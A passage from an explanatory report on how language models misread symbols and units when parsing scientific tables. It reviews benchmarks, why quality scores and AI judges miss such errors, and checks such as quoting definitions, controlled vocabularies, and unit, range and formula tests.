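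Much of that gap may come from differences between the tasks. The models had to summarise most of the scientific tables in full, in one or more paragraphs, while for the Wikipedia tables they had to write or complete a single sentence. The collection also has one fairer comparison, in which the models answered similar questions about tables from medical papers and company reports. The scores differed by only 1 to 3%, except on one measure, where they were 17% higher for the medical papers. So the experiment doesn't establish that scientific tables are harder when the task stays the same.

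The scores mostly measure how closely a model's text resembles a reference text. They can't show how many symbols the models misread.

Multiple-choice questions are easier to interpret. Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *TeleTables*, wrote 500 of them about tables in the technical standards for mobile networks. Each question has five options, so guessing would give 20%. The models answered each question 16 times, and the researchers marked the most frequent answer:

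| Model | Without the table | Table as HTML | Table as a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 56.8% | not tested |
| Gemma 27B | 32.2% | 81.0% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 36.2% | 85.6% | 77.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 40.6% | 91.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3 32B | 39.4% | 92.0% | not tested |

The models knew little about the standards without the tables, so they were clearly using them. Models trained to reason before answering did best. Even Qwen3 4B, which has only four billion parameters, scored 88.6%, compared with 82.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, when each had its best format. Long tables were harder. On single attempts, Qwen3 32B correctly answered every question about the shortest tables but only about 80% of those about the most complex ones.

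Pictures did worse than HTML here, but Borisova and colleagues found that pictures did slightly better than text on average. The best format evidently depends on the model and the tables.

A model can read a table's headings correctly and still get a TeleTables question wrong. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL 72B had to find a code for a four-layer signal in a table with four pairs of similar columns. It picked the right column and correctly wrote that the codes for four layers run from 424 to 703. It then rejected the correct option, 513, and chose 1022, which it had just listed as reserved.

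The way Ezzakri and colleagues built the test may also hide some misreadings. Language models wrote the questions, and other models checked them before people did. The researchers kept an easy question only if the checking model got it right at least three times out of four, and a hard one only if the model got it right at least once. This would tend to remove questions that depend on a heading the checking model misread every time.

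In *SciTables*, Alizade, Kong and Maity (2026) tested something closer to the cable parser's task. They collected 118,895 tables from computer science papers, each with a paragraph from the paper discussing it, and had five open models describe about 8,100 of them. Another language model rated the descriptions from 0 to 3. Mistral Small 24B did best, averaging 2.52 for both numerical precision and factual accuracy, while the lowest scores were 1.93 and 1.84.

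A misread heading should lower the factual accuracy rating, because the judge's instructions mention misinterpreted metrics. But the instructions group such mistakes with wrong values and wrong comparisons, so the average rating doesn't show how common the misreadings were.

Alizade and colleagues also removed the captions, which often explain a table's symbols. The models' descriptions then scored 0.01 to 0.05 lower for similarity in meaning to the authors' paragraphs, where the models averaged about 0.7. The models could have understood the headings less well, or they could simply have had fewer of the authors' words to reuse. The researchers don't report how removing captions affected the accuracy ratings.

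### How common are unit errors?

Wrong units were rare in the band-gap study and affected 7 of the 120 polymer records. They were rarer still in *CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a test of 520 physics problems at the level of a graduate course on solids and liquids. The best of the 18 models, Grok 4, solved about 29%. The researchers had GPT-4o sort the mistakes of the other 17 models into eight types. Each model made between 0 and 6 unit errors, for a total of 49 among nearly 6,500 labelled mistakes, or 0.8%. Misuse of physical concepts made up 58%.

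That doesn't mean models rarely get units wrong in tables. The problems supplied the symbols, and the prompt told the models not to introduce others, so there was little to misread. A model that chooses the wrong physical law may also never reach the point where units matter. The counts may be unreliable too, because GPT-4o did poorly on the same problems, and the rows for o3-mini and o4-mini have identical numbers in seven of the eight columns, which looks like a copying mistake.

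Unit errors in extracted data can be hard to see. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), an analysis of errors in data collected from papers, describes a program that changed a unit's label during conversion but left the number as it was. Such an error could turn a stress of 565 megapascals into 565 gigapascals, a thousand times too large. The analysis also mentions a quantity with two conventions that differ by a factor of two. A value moved from one convention to the other without conversion is wrong by that factor, even though its name and unit may look fine.

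Models also misread powers of ten. In one of the spall-strength papers, Gemini 3 Pro misread the small print on a graph's axis and multiplied the values by 10⁵ instead of 10⁶. A tester could call this a unit error or a value error. The choice is partly a matter of taste, and it changes the count.

### Results from newer models

None of the benchmark scores above comes from a model released in the second half of 2026. The closest study is *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026), which used Claude Fable 5, released in June. The researchers built software to collect experimental limits on the properties of dark matter from papers. For results taken from tables, the median error was 0.18 on a logarithmic scale, so a typical value was off by a factor of about 1.5.

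The value for tables is very uncertain because it comes from only four results. The value was also 0.18 for 129 results from text, and it was 0.13 for 116 from figures. The researchers warn against comparing these groups because they contain different papers. The errors don't show whether the model misunderstood a quantity, misread a number or made a mistake in a calculation.

They do describe one symbol error, caused by how the software matched symbols. Two of the quantities in these papers are gp, which describes how strongly a particle interacts with matter, and the product gs gp. The software found the familiar gp inside the product and allowed a conversion that didn't apply. It also skipped the human review that an unfamiliar quantity should have triggered.

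Newer models will probably do better on most of these tests. On LitXBench, scores for measurements already ranged from 0.51 for a small model to 0.71 for a large one. But progress on benchmarks that supply the definitions may not carry over to tables that lack them.

### Why the rates can't be combined

These results can't be averaged into a single error rate because the studies use different measures. The polymer audit reports a share of extracted records, LitXBench an F1 score, TeleTables a share of multiple-choice answers, and SciTables a rating out of three. A model that extracts only the easiest values can do well on the polymer audit's measure and badly on LitXBench's.

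The studies also differ in how much help the model had. Rameshbabu and colleagues defined every symbol, while Ning and colleagues named one quantity and let the tools search for it. An average across the studies would depend mostly on how many there were of each kind.

Even two studies that both measure how often symbols are misread could report different error rates for the same output, if one counts the symbols and the other counts the values they affect. Suppose a parser processes ten tables, each with one symbol that applies to all its values. Nine tables have 5 values each and one has 55, for 100 in total. If the parser misreads one symbol, it gets 10% of the symbols wrong, but the share of values it gets wrong is 55% if the symbol is in the large table and 5% if it is in a small one.

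## Why do common quality scores and AI judges miss the error?

For the cable table, most of the usual quality scores would stay high despite the misreading, so a tester who doesn't count misread symbols separately could miss them. Every score compares a parser's output with other material, such as the table's cells or a passage of text, and can reveal a wrong meaning only if that material contains the right one.

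### Matching numbers and words

Cell accuracy is the share of a table's cells that the output reproduces correctly. It measures value errors, and the cable parser's output has none. The output scores 12 out of 12 if the tester counts only numbers, and 18 out of 18 if they also count the names of the materials. Counting the three headings as well doesn't expose the error, because the output prints "k" next to every value it explains, so a program looking for that heading will find it.

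Other scores compare the output with a reference text by counting the words they share. Suppose the reference is "The relative permittivity of XLPE is 2.3". These are two invented outputs:

| Output | Meaning | Words also in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| The thermal conductivity of XLPE is 2.3 | wrong | 5 of 7 |
| XLPE has a dielectric constant of 2.3 | right | 3 of 7 |

The wrong sentence scores higher because it has the same structure as the reference. Scores that compare vectors instead of words are better at recognising synonyms, but they may also treat two properties of the same plastic as similar. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Chen and colleagues in which both kinds of score correlated only moderately with people's judgements of answers. It also cites a case in which word-matching scores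 were higher for a version of a question-answering system that human annotators disliked.

### Faithful to the wrong passage

For systems that use retrieval-augmented generation, testers often report a faithfulness score. The scoring software has a language model split an answer into claims and compare each one with the retrieved passages:

faithfulness = claims that the passages support / all claims in the answer

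Suppose a user asks, "What is the thermal conductivity of XLPE?", a question that is not from Sobhan and Haque's test. Their search would probably find the model's description of the cable table, which gives 2.3 as the thermal conductivity of XLPE. If the system answers "The thermal conductivity of XLPE is 2.3", the answer contains one claim and the description supports it, so its faithfulness is 1/1, a perfect score.

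Now suppose a better model recognises the mistake and answers "2.3 is the relative permittivity of XLPE". The description doesn't support that claim, so the correct answer scores 0/1.

The search might also return the manual's own definition of k. The passages would then contradict each other, and the result would depend on how the scoring model handled the conflict. It might still mark the wrong claim as supported, because one of the passages supports it.

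A faithfulness score can reveal a claim that a model invents while answering a question. In the cable case, the parser made the mistake earlier, while preparing the document store, so the error is already part of the evidence when someone asks a question. To catch it, the tester would have to compare the answer with the original page, including the table's title.

The same software usually reports several other scores. For the constructed question, they would probably come out like this:

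| Score | What the software compares | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer relevancy | the answer and the question | high |
| Context precision | the retrieved passages and the question | high |
| Context recall | the retrieved passages and a reference answer | depends on the reference |

Context recall has the best chance of exposing the error. If someone wrote the reference answer from the manual, it would state that XLPE has a dielectric constant of 2.3, or that the manual doesn't give a thermal conductivity. The parser's description supports neither statement. But this works only if the tester includes a question about this table and knows what k means.

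### The scores that Sobhan and Haque published

Sobhan and Haque tested their whole system on 50 questions, 35 about technical documents and 15 about general ones, such as storybooks. They took the reference answers directly from the source documents. Two evaluation programs, RAGAS and DeepEval, scored the results, both using Llama 3.3 70B as the judge:

| Score | RAGAS | DeepEval |
|---|---|---|
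| Faithfulness, all 50 questions | 94% | 96% |
| Faithfulness, 35 technical questions | 93.6% | 95.7% |
| Answer relevancy, all 50 questions | 87% | 93% |

The high faithfulness score shows that the answers mostly agreed with the retrieved passages. Sobhan and Haque interpret it as a sign that the answers are factually correct, but if a passage was itself a model's description of a table, the score doesn't measure whether that description was right.

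They don't report how many of the 50 questions depended on a table. In a separate comparison with an ordinary RAG system, they identify only one question as coming from a table, which asked for which gases transformer assets are recoverable. Their system's answer scored 0.5 for faithfulness and the ordinary system's scored 0, which they took as proof that their table extraction worked. One half-supported answer is weak evidence for that, and it doesn't show whether the system reads symbols correctly.

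The two programs also scored individual answers differently, even though they used the same judge. Sobhan and Haque print the scores for five questions about transformers. RAGAS gave the first answer 0.5 for faithfulness and DeepEval gave it 1, while for the fourth answer RAGAS gave 1 and DeepEval gave 0.75. They attribute the differences to RAGAS being stricter because it checks for exact words, but DeepEval was stricter on the fourth answer. So a faithfulness score depends partly on which program computes it, even for ordinary sentences about transformer tests.

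### Asking a second model

Instead of using these scores, a tester could ask another language model whether the explanation of the table is correct. That judge would catch the mistake only if it interpreted k differently from the first model, and there are several reasons it might not.

If the judge receives the same HTML as the parser, it also lacks the table's title. It has probably also learned to read k as thermal conductivity, and its prompt contains a fluent explanation that uses this meaning six times. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, found that a response could lead even a strong judge, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to overlook errors in how the response used a table. They solved the problem by giving the judge the correct answers, which a tester checking a new table doesn't have.

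In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often models share mistakes, though on other tasks. They had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, both models in a pair accepted the same false claim about 13% of the time on average. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

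They use a standard formula for how often this happens:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the first and second models accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models accept exactly the same false claims.

With the cable table, the parser has already made its mistake, so we want the chance that the judge makes it too. If both models have the same error rate p, dividing the formula by p gives:

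P(judge accepts, given that the parser did) = p + ρ(1 − p)

Gorbett and colleagues measured an average ρ of 0.25 for the models' text answers. The table below shows what that would mean for two invented error rates, with a higher correlation for comparison:

| False claims that each model accepts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 33% | 55% |
| 30% | 30% | 48% | 65% |

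A judge that accepts only 10% of false claims overall would therefore accept about a third of the parser's false claims, even at the moderate correlation. These studies did not measure ρ for symbol meanings, where a shared habit could make it higher. Gorbett and colleagues also note that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's writing than when both judge fixed claims.

A judge from another company may still miss the error. Sobhan and Haque had in effect used one, since Google made Gemma and Meta made Llama. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models from different families with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to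 8.9%. The models' individual error rates also mattered, and a model from another family isn't necessarily more accurate.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they are more accurate models. Two related Llama models agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.9%. A more accurate judge may still be worth using because it makes fewer mistakes overall, but the mistakes it does make are more likely to match the parser's.

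### Asking nine models

A panel of judges has the same weakness. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labelled 1,000 items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the items. If their errors had been independent, this should have happened less than once.

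Majority voting can even make answers less accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a multiple-choice test in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it. Similarly, if eight of nine models misread k as thermal conductivity and the ninth correctly read it as relative permittivity, a majority vote would discard the correct reading.

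A tester can also look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues gave their models pairs of opposite claims, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and the tester doesn't need to know which. Depending on the version of the experiment, 30% to 78% of the errors that two models shared in their text answers came with such a contradiction. In the other shared errors, at least one of the models was consistent, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. A judge makes the same kind of error if it says yes to "k is thermal conductivity" and no to "k is relative permittivity" when the second claim is true.

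### Judges that compare a table with its picture

The correlation studies used general claims, labels and legal questions, not parsed tables. Reducto, which sells document-parsing software and so has a commercial interest in the subject, published a more direct test. In *The false positive problem*, Billa, Hu and Agarwal (2026) showed seven models pictures of 538 tables, each paired once with HTML that matched exactly and once with HTML that had one error inserted.

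The judges sometimes reported transcription errors in tables that had none. One picture contained the misprint "Pre-Primany / Primany", and five of the seven models rejected the matching HTML because they misread the picture as "Pre-Primary / Primary". They substituted the usual spelling for the printed one, and a model may make a similar substitution when it sees an unexplained k.

The inserted errors included misspelled cells, missing columns and changes in punctuation or formatting. A judge could have found all of them without knowing what any column measured, so even a perfect score on this test wouldn't show whether the judge can detect misread symbols.

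### Critics trained to find table errors

AI checkers can be useful for tables. Yang and colleagues trained a small one that works, though on a different kind of error.

They studied data referencing errors, in which a model can read a table's format but cites the wrong content or leaves out content it needs. In one example, a model asked about an award took "Nikkan Sports Grand Prix (Fall)" from the "Organization" column, when the "Award" column contained "Best Supporting Actress". In another, a model listed the rows of a table and skipped the one for 23 October.

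They tested models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters (for Llama 4 Scout, counting only those used for each token), and all of them made such errors. On questions about Wikipedia tables, the share of responses with at least one error ranged from 5.7% for gpt-oss-20b to 46.5% for Llama 4 Scout. Telling Qwen3-8B not to omit, miscite or invent anything reduced its share only from 14.0% to 12.5%.

Many of these errors leave the final answer correct, so the common practice of scoring only that answer misses them. Qwen3-8B still reached the right answer in 47% of its responses with referencing errors. On SciTab, where the model decides whether a scientific table supports a claim, the figure was 66%. A model can misquote a number there and still correctly answer "true" or "false".

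To reduce the errors, Yang and colleagues used a critic, a second model that looks for them while the first one works. They split each response into segments, and when the critic found an error, the first model wrote the segment again, up to eight times. They tried this with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had the correct answers, and with a four-billion-parameter critic of their own, which did not. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct final answers:

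| Model and questions | No critic | Small critic | Sonnet 3.7 with the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-7B, TableBench | 54.8% | 61.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Wikipedia tables | 55.7% | 58.5% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, Wikipedia tables | 77.1% | 78.3% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, company reports | 63.2% | 63.5% | 63.6% |

Yang and colleagues highlight the gain of up to 12.0 percentage points in the first row, which required a judge that had the correct answers. The small critic's best gain was 6.9 points. Models that were already fairly accurate gained much less.

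After training, the small critic had an F1 of 78.2% at detecting the errors, up from 69.5%. Half of the 3,600 test segments contained an error, so a program that flagged every segment would have an F1 of 66.7% (50% precision and 100% recall). The critic was clearly better than that but far from reliable. Its F1 measures agreement with Sonnet 3.7's labels, which were right 92.7% of the time in a manual check.

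### A wrong meaning with the right cells

Suppose this critic received the cable table and the sentence that calls 3.5 "the thermal conductivity (k) of impregnated paper". The row and value are correct, k is the heading of the value's column, and nothing is missing. The sentence therefore contains no data referencing error by Yang and colleagues' definition.

If we replace "thermal conductivity" with "relative permittivity", the sentence still refers to the same cells, so comparing the text with the cells must give both versions the same result. Making the critic more accurate at that comparison won't help, because even a perfect critic would accept both.

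A critic is a language model, so it could use knowledge from outside the table to flag 3.5 as far too high for the thermal conductivity of paper. But its instructions don't include this check, and its training probably gave it little practice. Most of its training tables came from Wikipedia, where headings such as "Award" need no explanation. Yang and colleagues also trained a version on four kinds of artificial errors, and it did worse than the untrained model in some settings, including questions about company reports. We should therefore not expect a critic that learns to find miscopied values to detect misread symbols as well.

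### What specialists notice

People can supply the knowledge that a comparison of cells leaves out, but the choice of people matters. Martin-Boyle and colleagues studied a system that answers questions about scientific papers. Three scientists with 15 to 40 years of experience examined its answers about their own papers. From 68 questions and answers, the team listed 20 error patterns in seven categories, including invented technical terms and fabricated citations. Ten other scientists then tried the list on answers about papers they had written.

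In one case, someone asked how researchers tested a microphone array before using it. The answer described a real test, in which 8 of the 185 microphones had problems. The system's developer noted only that the answer lacked detail. The specialist knew that an earlier test had produced most of the lessons for improving the array, and so recorded both an omission and an error in the order of events.

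The ten scientists readily noticed wrong and incomplete answers, but the list seemed to help them find problems they had overlooked, particularly subtle inventions and faulty citations. Even people judging answers about their own work missed problems when nothing prompted them to look, so it is less surprising that two electrical engineers missed the meaning of k in someone else's table. Many evaluations don't involve specialists. In a survey cited by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, only 28% of the studies in which people judged computer-generated text used experts in the subject.

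In a November 2026 dispute about astrophysics, specialists checked an AI reviewer's claims, though the dispute did not test table parsing. Casey Handmer had used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit published papers and announced 872 major errors. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that most of the roughly 50,000 papers were only shallowly screened for problems such as plagiarism and retractions, and that this screening found very little. The 872 claims came from 659 papers that the model checked in more detail.

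Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to check a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first concerned a 2015 paper that compares simulated galaxies with real ones. The audit flagged the paper's statement that the two agree. Torrey thought the statement was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and didn't consider it an error. He also said the audit's correction relied too heavily on one calibration method, which astronomers generally avoid using alone because of its known uncertainty. Torrey had no obvious motive to defend the paper, since he co-wrote another paper criticising its claim.

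The audit's objection was specific and technical, and a reader from another field would have struggled to tell it from a real discovery. But Torrey examined only a few of the 872 claims, so his verdicts don't show how many of the others are wrong.

Other AI reviews have held up better. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI to check a few dozen mathematics papers. The AI reported mistakes in five of them, and he confirmed all five, including one in the proof of a theorem in his own 2023 paper. This is a good result, though a checker whose reports are right only half the time would get five out of five about once in 32 attempts, and the count doesn't include any mistakes the AI missed.

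Both men were well placed to judge, because Torrey chose papers he knew and Castillo-Ramirez had wondered for some time whether the calculation in his own paper was right. Someone who uses a parser to avoid reading hundreds of unfamiliar papers can't have that kind of knowledge about every table.

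## Which checks can catch a misread symbol?

Nobody who parses hundreds of papers can look up every symbol, so software has to find the doubtful ones. The cable table has three clues to the meaning of k: the title defines the letter, the column has no unit, and the values are far too high for the thermal conductivity of plastics. Software can check each clue, but only if the parser has kept it.

### Asking for the definition

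Sobhan and Haque's parser gave the model nothing from the document except the table's HTML. A more careful parser would add the title or caption, the footnotes, the paragraphs that mention the table and any list of symbols. For the cable table, the nine-word title would have been enough.

A model can ignore a definition even when it has one, as the experiments with redefined constants showed. The prompt should therefore make the model copy out the words that define each symbol. An ordinary program can then search the document for those words, which takes very little computation and exposes an invented quotation. The program can also test whether the quotation contains both the symbol and the name that the model chose. For example, if the quotation is "Typical values of dielectric constant k", the program will reject thermal conductivity as the meaning of k. It will accept relative permittivity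 if it has a list of synonyms, because "dielectric constant" is an older name for the same quantity.

If the document doesn't define a symbol, the model should write "undefined". Sobhan and Haque's prompt didn't include this option. In *From unstructured to structured*, Chen, Xu and Cheng (2026) recommend a similar label, "uncertain", for ambiguous values. They warn that models tend to remove an author's uncertainty, for example by recording "approximately 400 °C" as "400 °C".

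The parser should also store the original symbol next to its interpretation. A record for the cable table could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Symbol as printed | k |
| Unit as printed | none |
| Quotation | "Typical values of dielectric constant k and tan δ" |
| Where it is | title of the table |
| Meaning | relative permittivity |
| Status | defined |

If a database stores only the words "thermal conductivity", six wrong values from this table look just like correct ones from other papers. Storing the symbol and its source too lets anyone who discovers the mistake find and correct all six at once.

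A model could accurately quote a definition that doesn't apply to the table. For example, the same manual uses k for a calibration constant seven pages after the cable table. The program should prefer a definition in the table's own title or section, and flag any symbol for which it finds two definitions.

### Linking symbols in old building materials

*Automated Extraction of Mechanical Constitutive Models from Scientific Literature* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links symbols to definitions in this way. It collects equations for how mortar, stone, timber and other materials in historic buildings deform under load. In this field, φ can mean either porosity (the share of a material that is empty space) or the internal friction angle (a measure of how strongly its grains resist sliding). E can mean stiffness in one paper and activation energy in another.

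A cheap model first reads the opening of each paper and discards the irrelevant ones. A stronger model then finds each remaining paper's final equation and stores every symbol with a definition based on the surrounding text. The system kept 113 of more than 2,000 papers.

Experts found 222 equations in those 113 papers. The system extracted 185 of them correctly, missed 37, and produced 45 wrong entries. Its precision was 185/230, or 80.4%, and its recall was 185/222, or 83.3%. An equation counted as correct only if its form and physical meaning matched the experts' version, so a misread symbol should have counted as an error.

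The 45 wrong entries also include invented equations and intermediate steps from a derivation, and Hu and colleagues don't count misread symbols separately. They attribute most of the remaining errors to unusual table layouts in older PDFs. They didn't test the system without its definitions. The experiment therefore shows that a model can do this work fairly well, but it doesn't show how many misreadings the definitions prevented.

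The system also has an automatic check that sends an output back to the model if a field is missing or has the wrong format. That check would accept "k: thermal conductivity" because both the symbol and its meaning are filled in.

### What a source can and can't prove

Source tracking means keeping a quotation for every extracted value. *Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature* (Wang, Raj and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of it on 100 papers about alloys with several main metals. These papers describe 396 materials, and the system looked for 47 facts about each, covering its composition, processing, internal structure and properties.

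The researchers compared three versions, all using OpenAI's o3-mini. The first extracted everything in a single pass. The second worked in stages, starting with the list of materials and ending with a review of all the results. The third used the same stages but also stored the source text for each value and passed it to the next stage.

| Measure | One pass | Stages | Stages with sources |
|---|---|---|---|
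| F1 for all 47 facts | 0.869 | 0.886 | 0.959 |
| Materials missed or invented | 49 | 43 | 13 |
| Recall for properties | 0.896 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Precision for properties | 0.978 | 0.970 | 0.941 |

The sources helped most with keeping track of materials. Without them, the model could fail to connect a phrase such as "the FSA specimen" to the material it referred to. When the researchers added sources, the system found nearly every property, but a larger share of the properties it reported were wrong, with precision falling from 0.970 to 0.941.

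Wang, Raj and colleagues sorted the 40 property errors of the version with sources:

| Error | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion, usually giving one material's value to another | 62.5% | 25 |
| Omission | 25% | 10 |
| Unwarranted inference | 12.5% | 5 |

One paper described an alloy as staying ductile "even at a high yield strength approaching 1.0 GPa". The model recorded the yield strength as exactly 1.0 GPa, although the paper gave the actual figure elsewhere. A program that searched for the quotation would miss this error, because the quotation appears in the paper and contains both the number and the name of the property.

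A model can also draw an unwarranted inference from a perfect source. Another paper gave the strength of an alloy's base metal as 165 MPa and the contribution of small particles as 244.3 MPa. The model added them and recorded 409 MPa as a measured strength. Many omissions, by contrast, occurred because the model failed to do a necessary calculation, such as working out one sample's strength from how much it differed from another's.

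None of the three categories is symbol misreading, and the confusion errors mostly concern which material a number belongs to, so the breakdown doesn't show whether source tracking reduces misread symbols. It also shows that a real quotation can fail to support the record. In those cases, the quotation mainly helps a person find the mistake quickly.

Source tracking also makes the model read more. Each stage receives the full paper and everything extracted so far, an average of about 21,500 tokens per paper.

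### Giving each quantity one name

Once a parser has a name for a column, it can link that name to a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list in which every quantity has a permanent identifier. QUDT, for example, covers quantities and units. A list of synonyms maps "dielectric constant" and "relative permittivity" to the same entry, much as canonical identifiers do in LitXBench. The entry can also state which units the quantity may have.

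Many names specify more than a quantity. "Systolic blood pressure" combines a property (pressure), the thing that has it (blood) and a condition (while the heart is contracting). An international group of data specialists developed the I-ADOPT framework, which splits names into such parts so that software can link each one separately. In I-ADOPT, the thing being measured is the "object of interest", the material or body around it is the "matrix", and any condition is a "constraint".

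Magagna, Rastegar and colleagues give an example in *From Scientific Variables to Knowledge Graphs* where the unit shows that a variable's name is wrong. A dataset lists the "mass concentration" of a pesticide residue in the wet flesh of oysters, in micrograms per kilogram. Strictly, a mass concentration is a mass per volume, so a value in micrograms per kilogram must be a mass fraction. A specialist first corrects the name, then splits the description and links "mass fraction" to its entry in QUDT. I-ADOPT leaves the unit out of the finished description because the same quantity can have several units. A parser that dropped the unit before the name was corrected would lose the evidence of the error.

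To test whether models can do the splitting, Magagna and colleagues collected 102 variables from several sciences, and 15 specialists reviewed the correct answers. Only 21 of the original descriptions were ready to split. The others needed changes first, often because they assumed knowledge of the field.

The best model, Qwen with 32 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.45 when its wording had to match the reference exactly and 0.46 when a close match was enough. An expert review was more informative, because it accepted synonyms and other valid ways to split a variable:

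| Grade | Share |
|---|---|
| Good | 10.5% |
| Acceptable | 25.3% |
| Weak, with something relevant missing | 31.6% |
| Wrong | 32.6% |

The model did best on the property itself, getting it right about 72% of the time. This is the part closest to interpreting a column heading, though the model started from a written description rather than a single letter. The test covered four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and the small GPT-4o mini, so it doesn't show how well the strongest current models would do. The models were also told to use only the information in the description, while the reference answers often included knowledge that wasn't stated there.

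A search for the correct term can still return the wrong entry. Magagna and colleagues searched Wikidata, a public database of concepts, for the correct terms, and the top result was right 65.6% of the time. When a small model reordered the results using the variable's full description, accuracy rose to 75.9%, which still left about a quarter of the links wrong.

Linking the label in the cable table to an official identifier would have been easy, but it would not have caught the error, because the wrong label has a valid identifier too. The review *LLM-driven materials knowledge extraction* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an unsupported fact can enter a database and later turn up in a search as apparent evidence. An official identifier makes that more likely, because later users have less reason to doubt the fact.

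The identifier is still useful because a program can use it to look up the properties a quantity should have, such as its unit. The entry for thermal conductivity can give the expected unit as watts per metre-kelvin. The cable table's column has no unit, so the program could flag the mismatch.

### Checking units and ranges

A dimension check breaks a unit down into base units such as metres, kilograms and seconds. For example, W/(m·K) becomes kg·m/(s³·K), which no conversion can turn into a pure number. If a table gives σ in megapascals, the check can rule out electrical conductivity, because conductivity is measured in siemens per metre, which has different dimensions.

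The review by Yang, Wang and colleagues lists confusion over units and kinds of quantity as one of five main types of extraction error. In one example, a model reads "500", a furnace temperature, as a spacing in a crystal. A dimension check gives the same answer every time, unlike a second model's opinion. Chen, Xu and Cheng advise leaving unit conversion and arithmetic to ordinary software. Writing the rules for a dimension check takes work, though, because every field has its own units and conventions.

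The dimensional check can't tell apart quantities with the same dimensions. Yield strength, tensile strength and stiffness can all be in megapascals. Relative permittivity, loss tangent, refractive index and strain are all pure numbers, so any of them could replace another without causing an error. Powers of ten have no dimensions either. If a header is "tan δ (×10⁻³)" and the entry below it is 8, the program will accept a loss tangent of either 0.008 or 8,000.

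When a unit is missing, the program can only flag the entry for review, because the author may have left the unit out by mistake. The parser must keep the printed unit separate from any unit the model adds. Otherwise, a model that misreads k as thermal conductivity can add W/(m·K) to match, and the check will pass.

A range check compares the values with what is physically likely. Its usefulness depends on how narrow the range is. Every k in the cable table would pass if the range for thermal conductivity were wide enough to include both aerogel and copper, but all six values fall outside Qi and Boggs's range for polymers.

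The number of cells that fail a range check helps identify the cause. A single failure is probably a value error, but if the whole column fails, the name or unit is more likely to be wrong. A range check can still miss a wrong meaning when two quantities have similar values, as permittivity and thermal resistivity do in cable insulation. It can also flag a real discovery as an error, so a person should review a failed column instead of having it deleted automatically.

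Hu and colleagues describe a model that used the likely range of a value to interpret a column header. In a table about clay mixed with water, the viscosity column was headed "η∞ × 10³", and one cell contained 2.33. The header could mean that the viscosity is 0.00233 or 2,330 pascal-seconds. The viscosity of water is about 0.001 pascal-seconds, so the model chose 0.00233. NIST's rules for headers give the same result.

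This is one example that the researchers chose to show. A model that changes unlikely values into likely ones will sometimes alter an unusual measurement that was correct. Storing the printed header and cell next to the interpreted value lets someone undo the change.

### Comparing columns with each other

Some tables contain several quantities that a formula connects. If the parser has interpreted all of them correctly, the numbers should fit the formula.

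Thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity, are a good example. Researchers rate them by a number called ZT:

ZT = S²σT / κ

S is the Seebeck coefficient, the voltage the material produces per degree of temperature difference. σ is the material's electrical conductivity, T its absolute temperature and κ its thermal conductivity. A good material produces a high voltage and conducts electricity well but heat badly. ZT is a pure number because the units cancel.

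Suppose that a table contains these invented but realistic values:

- S = 200 μV/K
- σ = 1,000 S/cm
- T = 600 K
- κ = 1.5 W/(m·K)
- ZT = 1.6

To use the formula, we convert everything to standard units. S is 2 × 10⁻⁴ V/K, so S² is 4 × 10⁻⁸. A centimetre is a hundredth of a metre, so σ is 100,000 S/m. Then:

ZT = (4 × 10⁻⁸ × 100,000 × 600) / 1.5 = 1.6

The result matches the printed ZT. If the parser misreads the unit of σ as S/m, it still copies 1,000 correctly, and a broad range check would accept the value because 1,000 S/m is a possible conductivity. But the formula then gives a ZT of 0.016, one hundredth of the printed value.

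The same calculation shows what other misreadings would do:

| Misreading | Calculated ZT |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6 |
| σ in S/m, when the table has S/cm | 0.016 |
| Temperature of 327 °C read as 327 K | 0.87 |
| κ taken from a column for only part of the thermal conductivity, with a value of 0.5 | 4.8 |
| S of −200 μV/K read as +200 μV/K | 1.6 |

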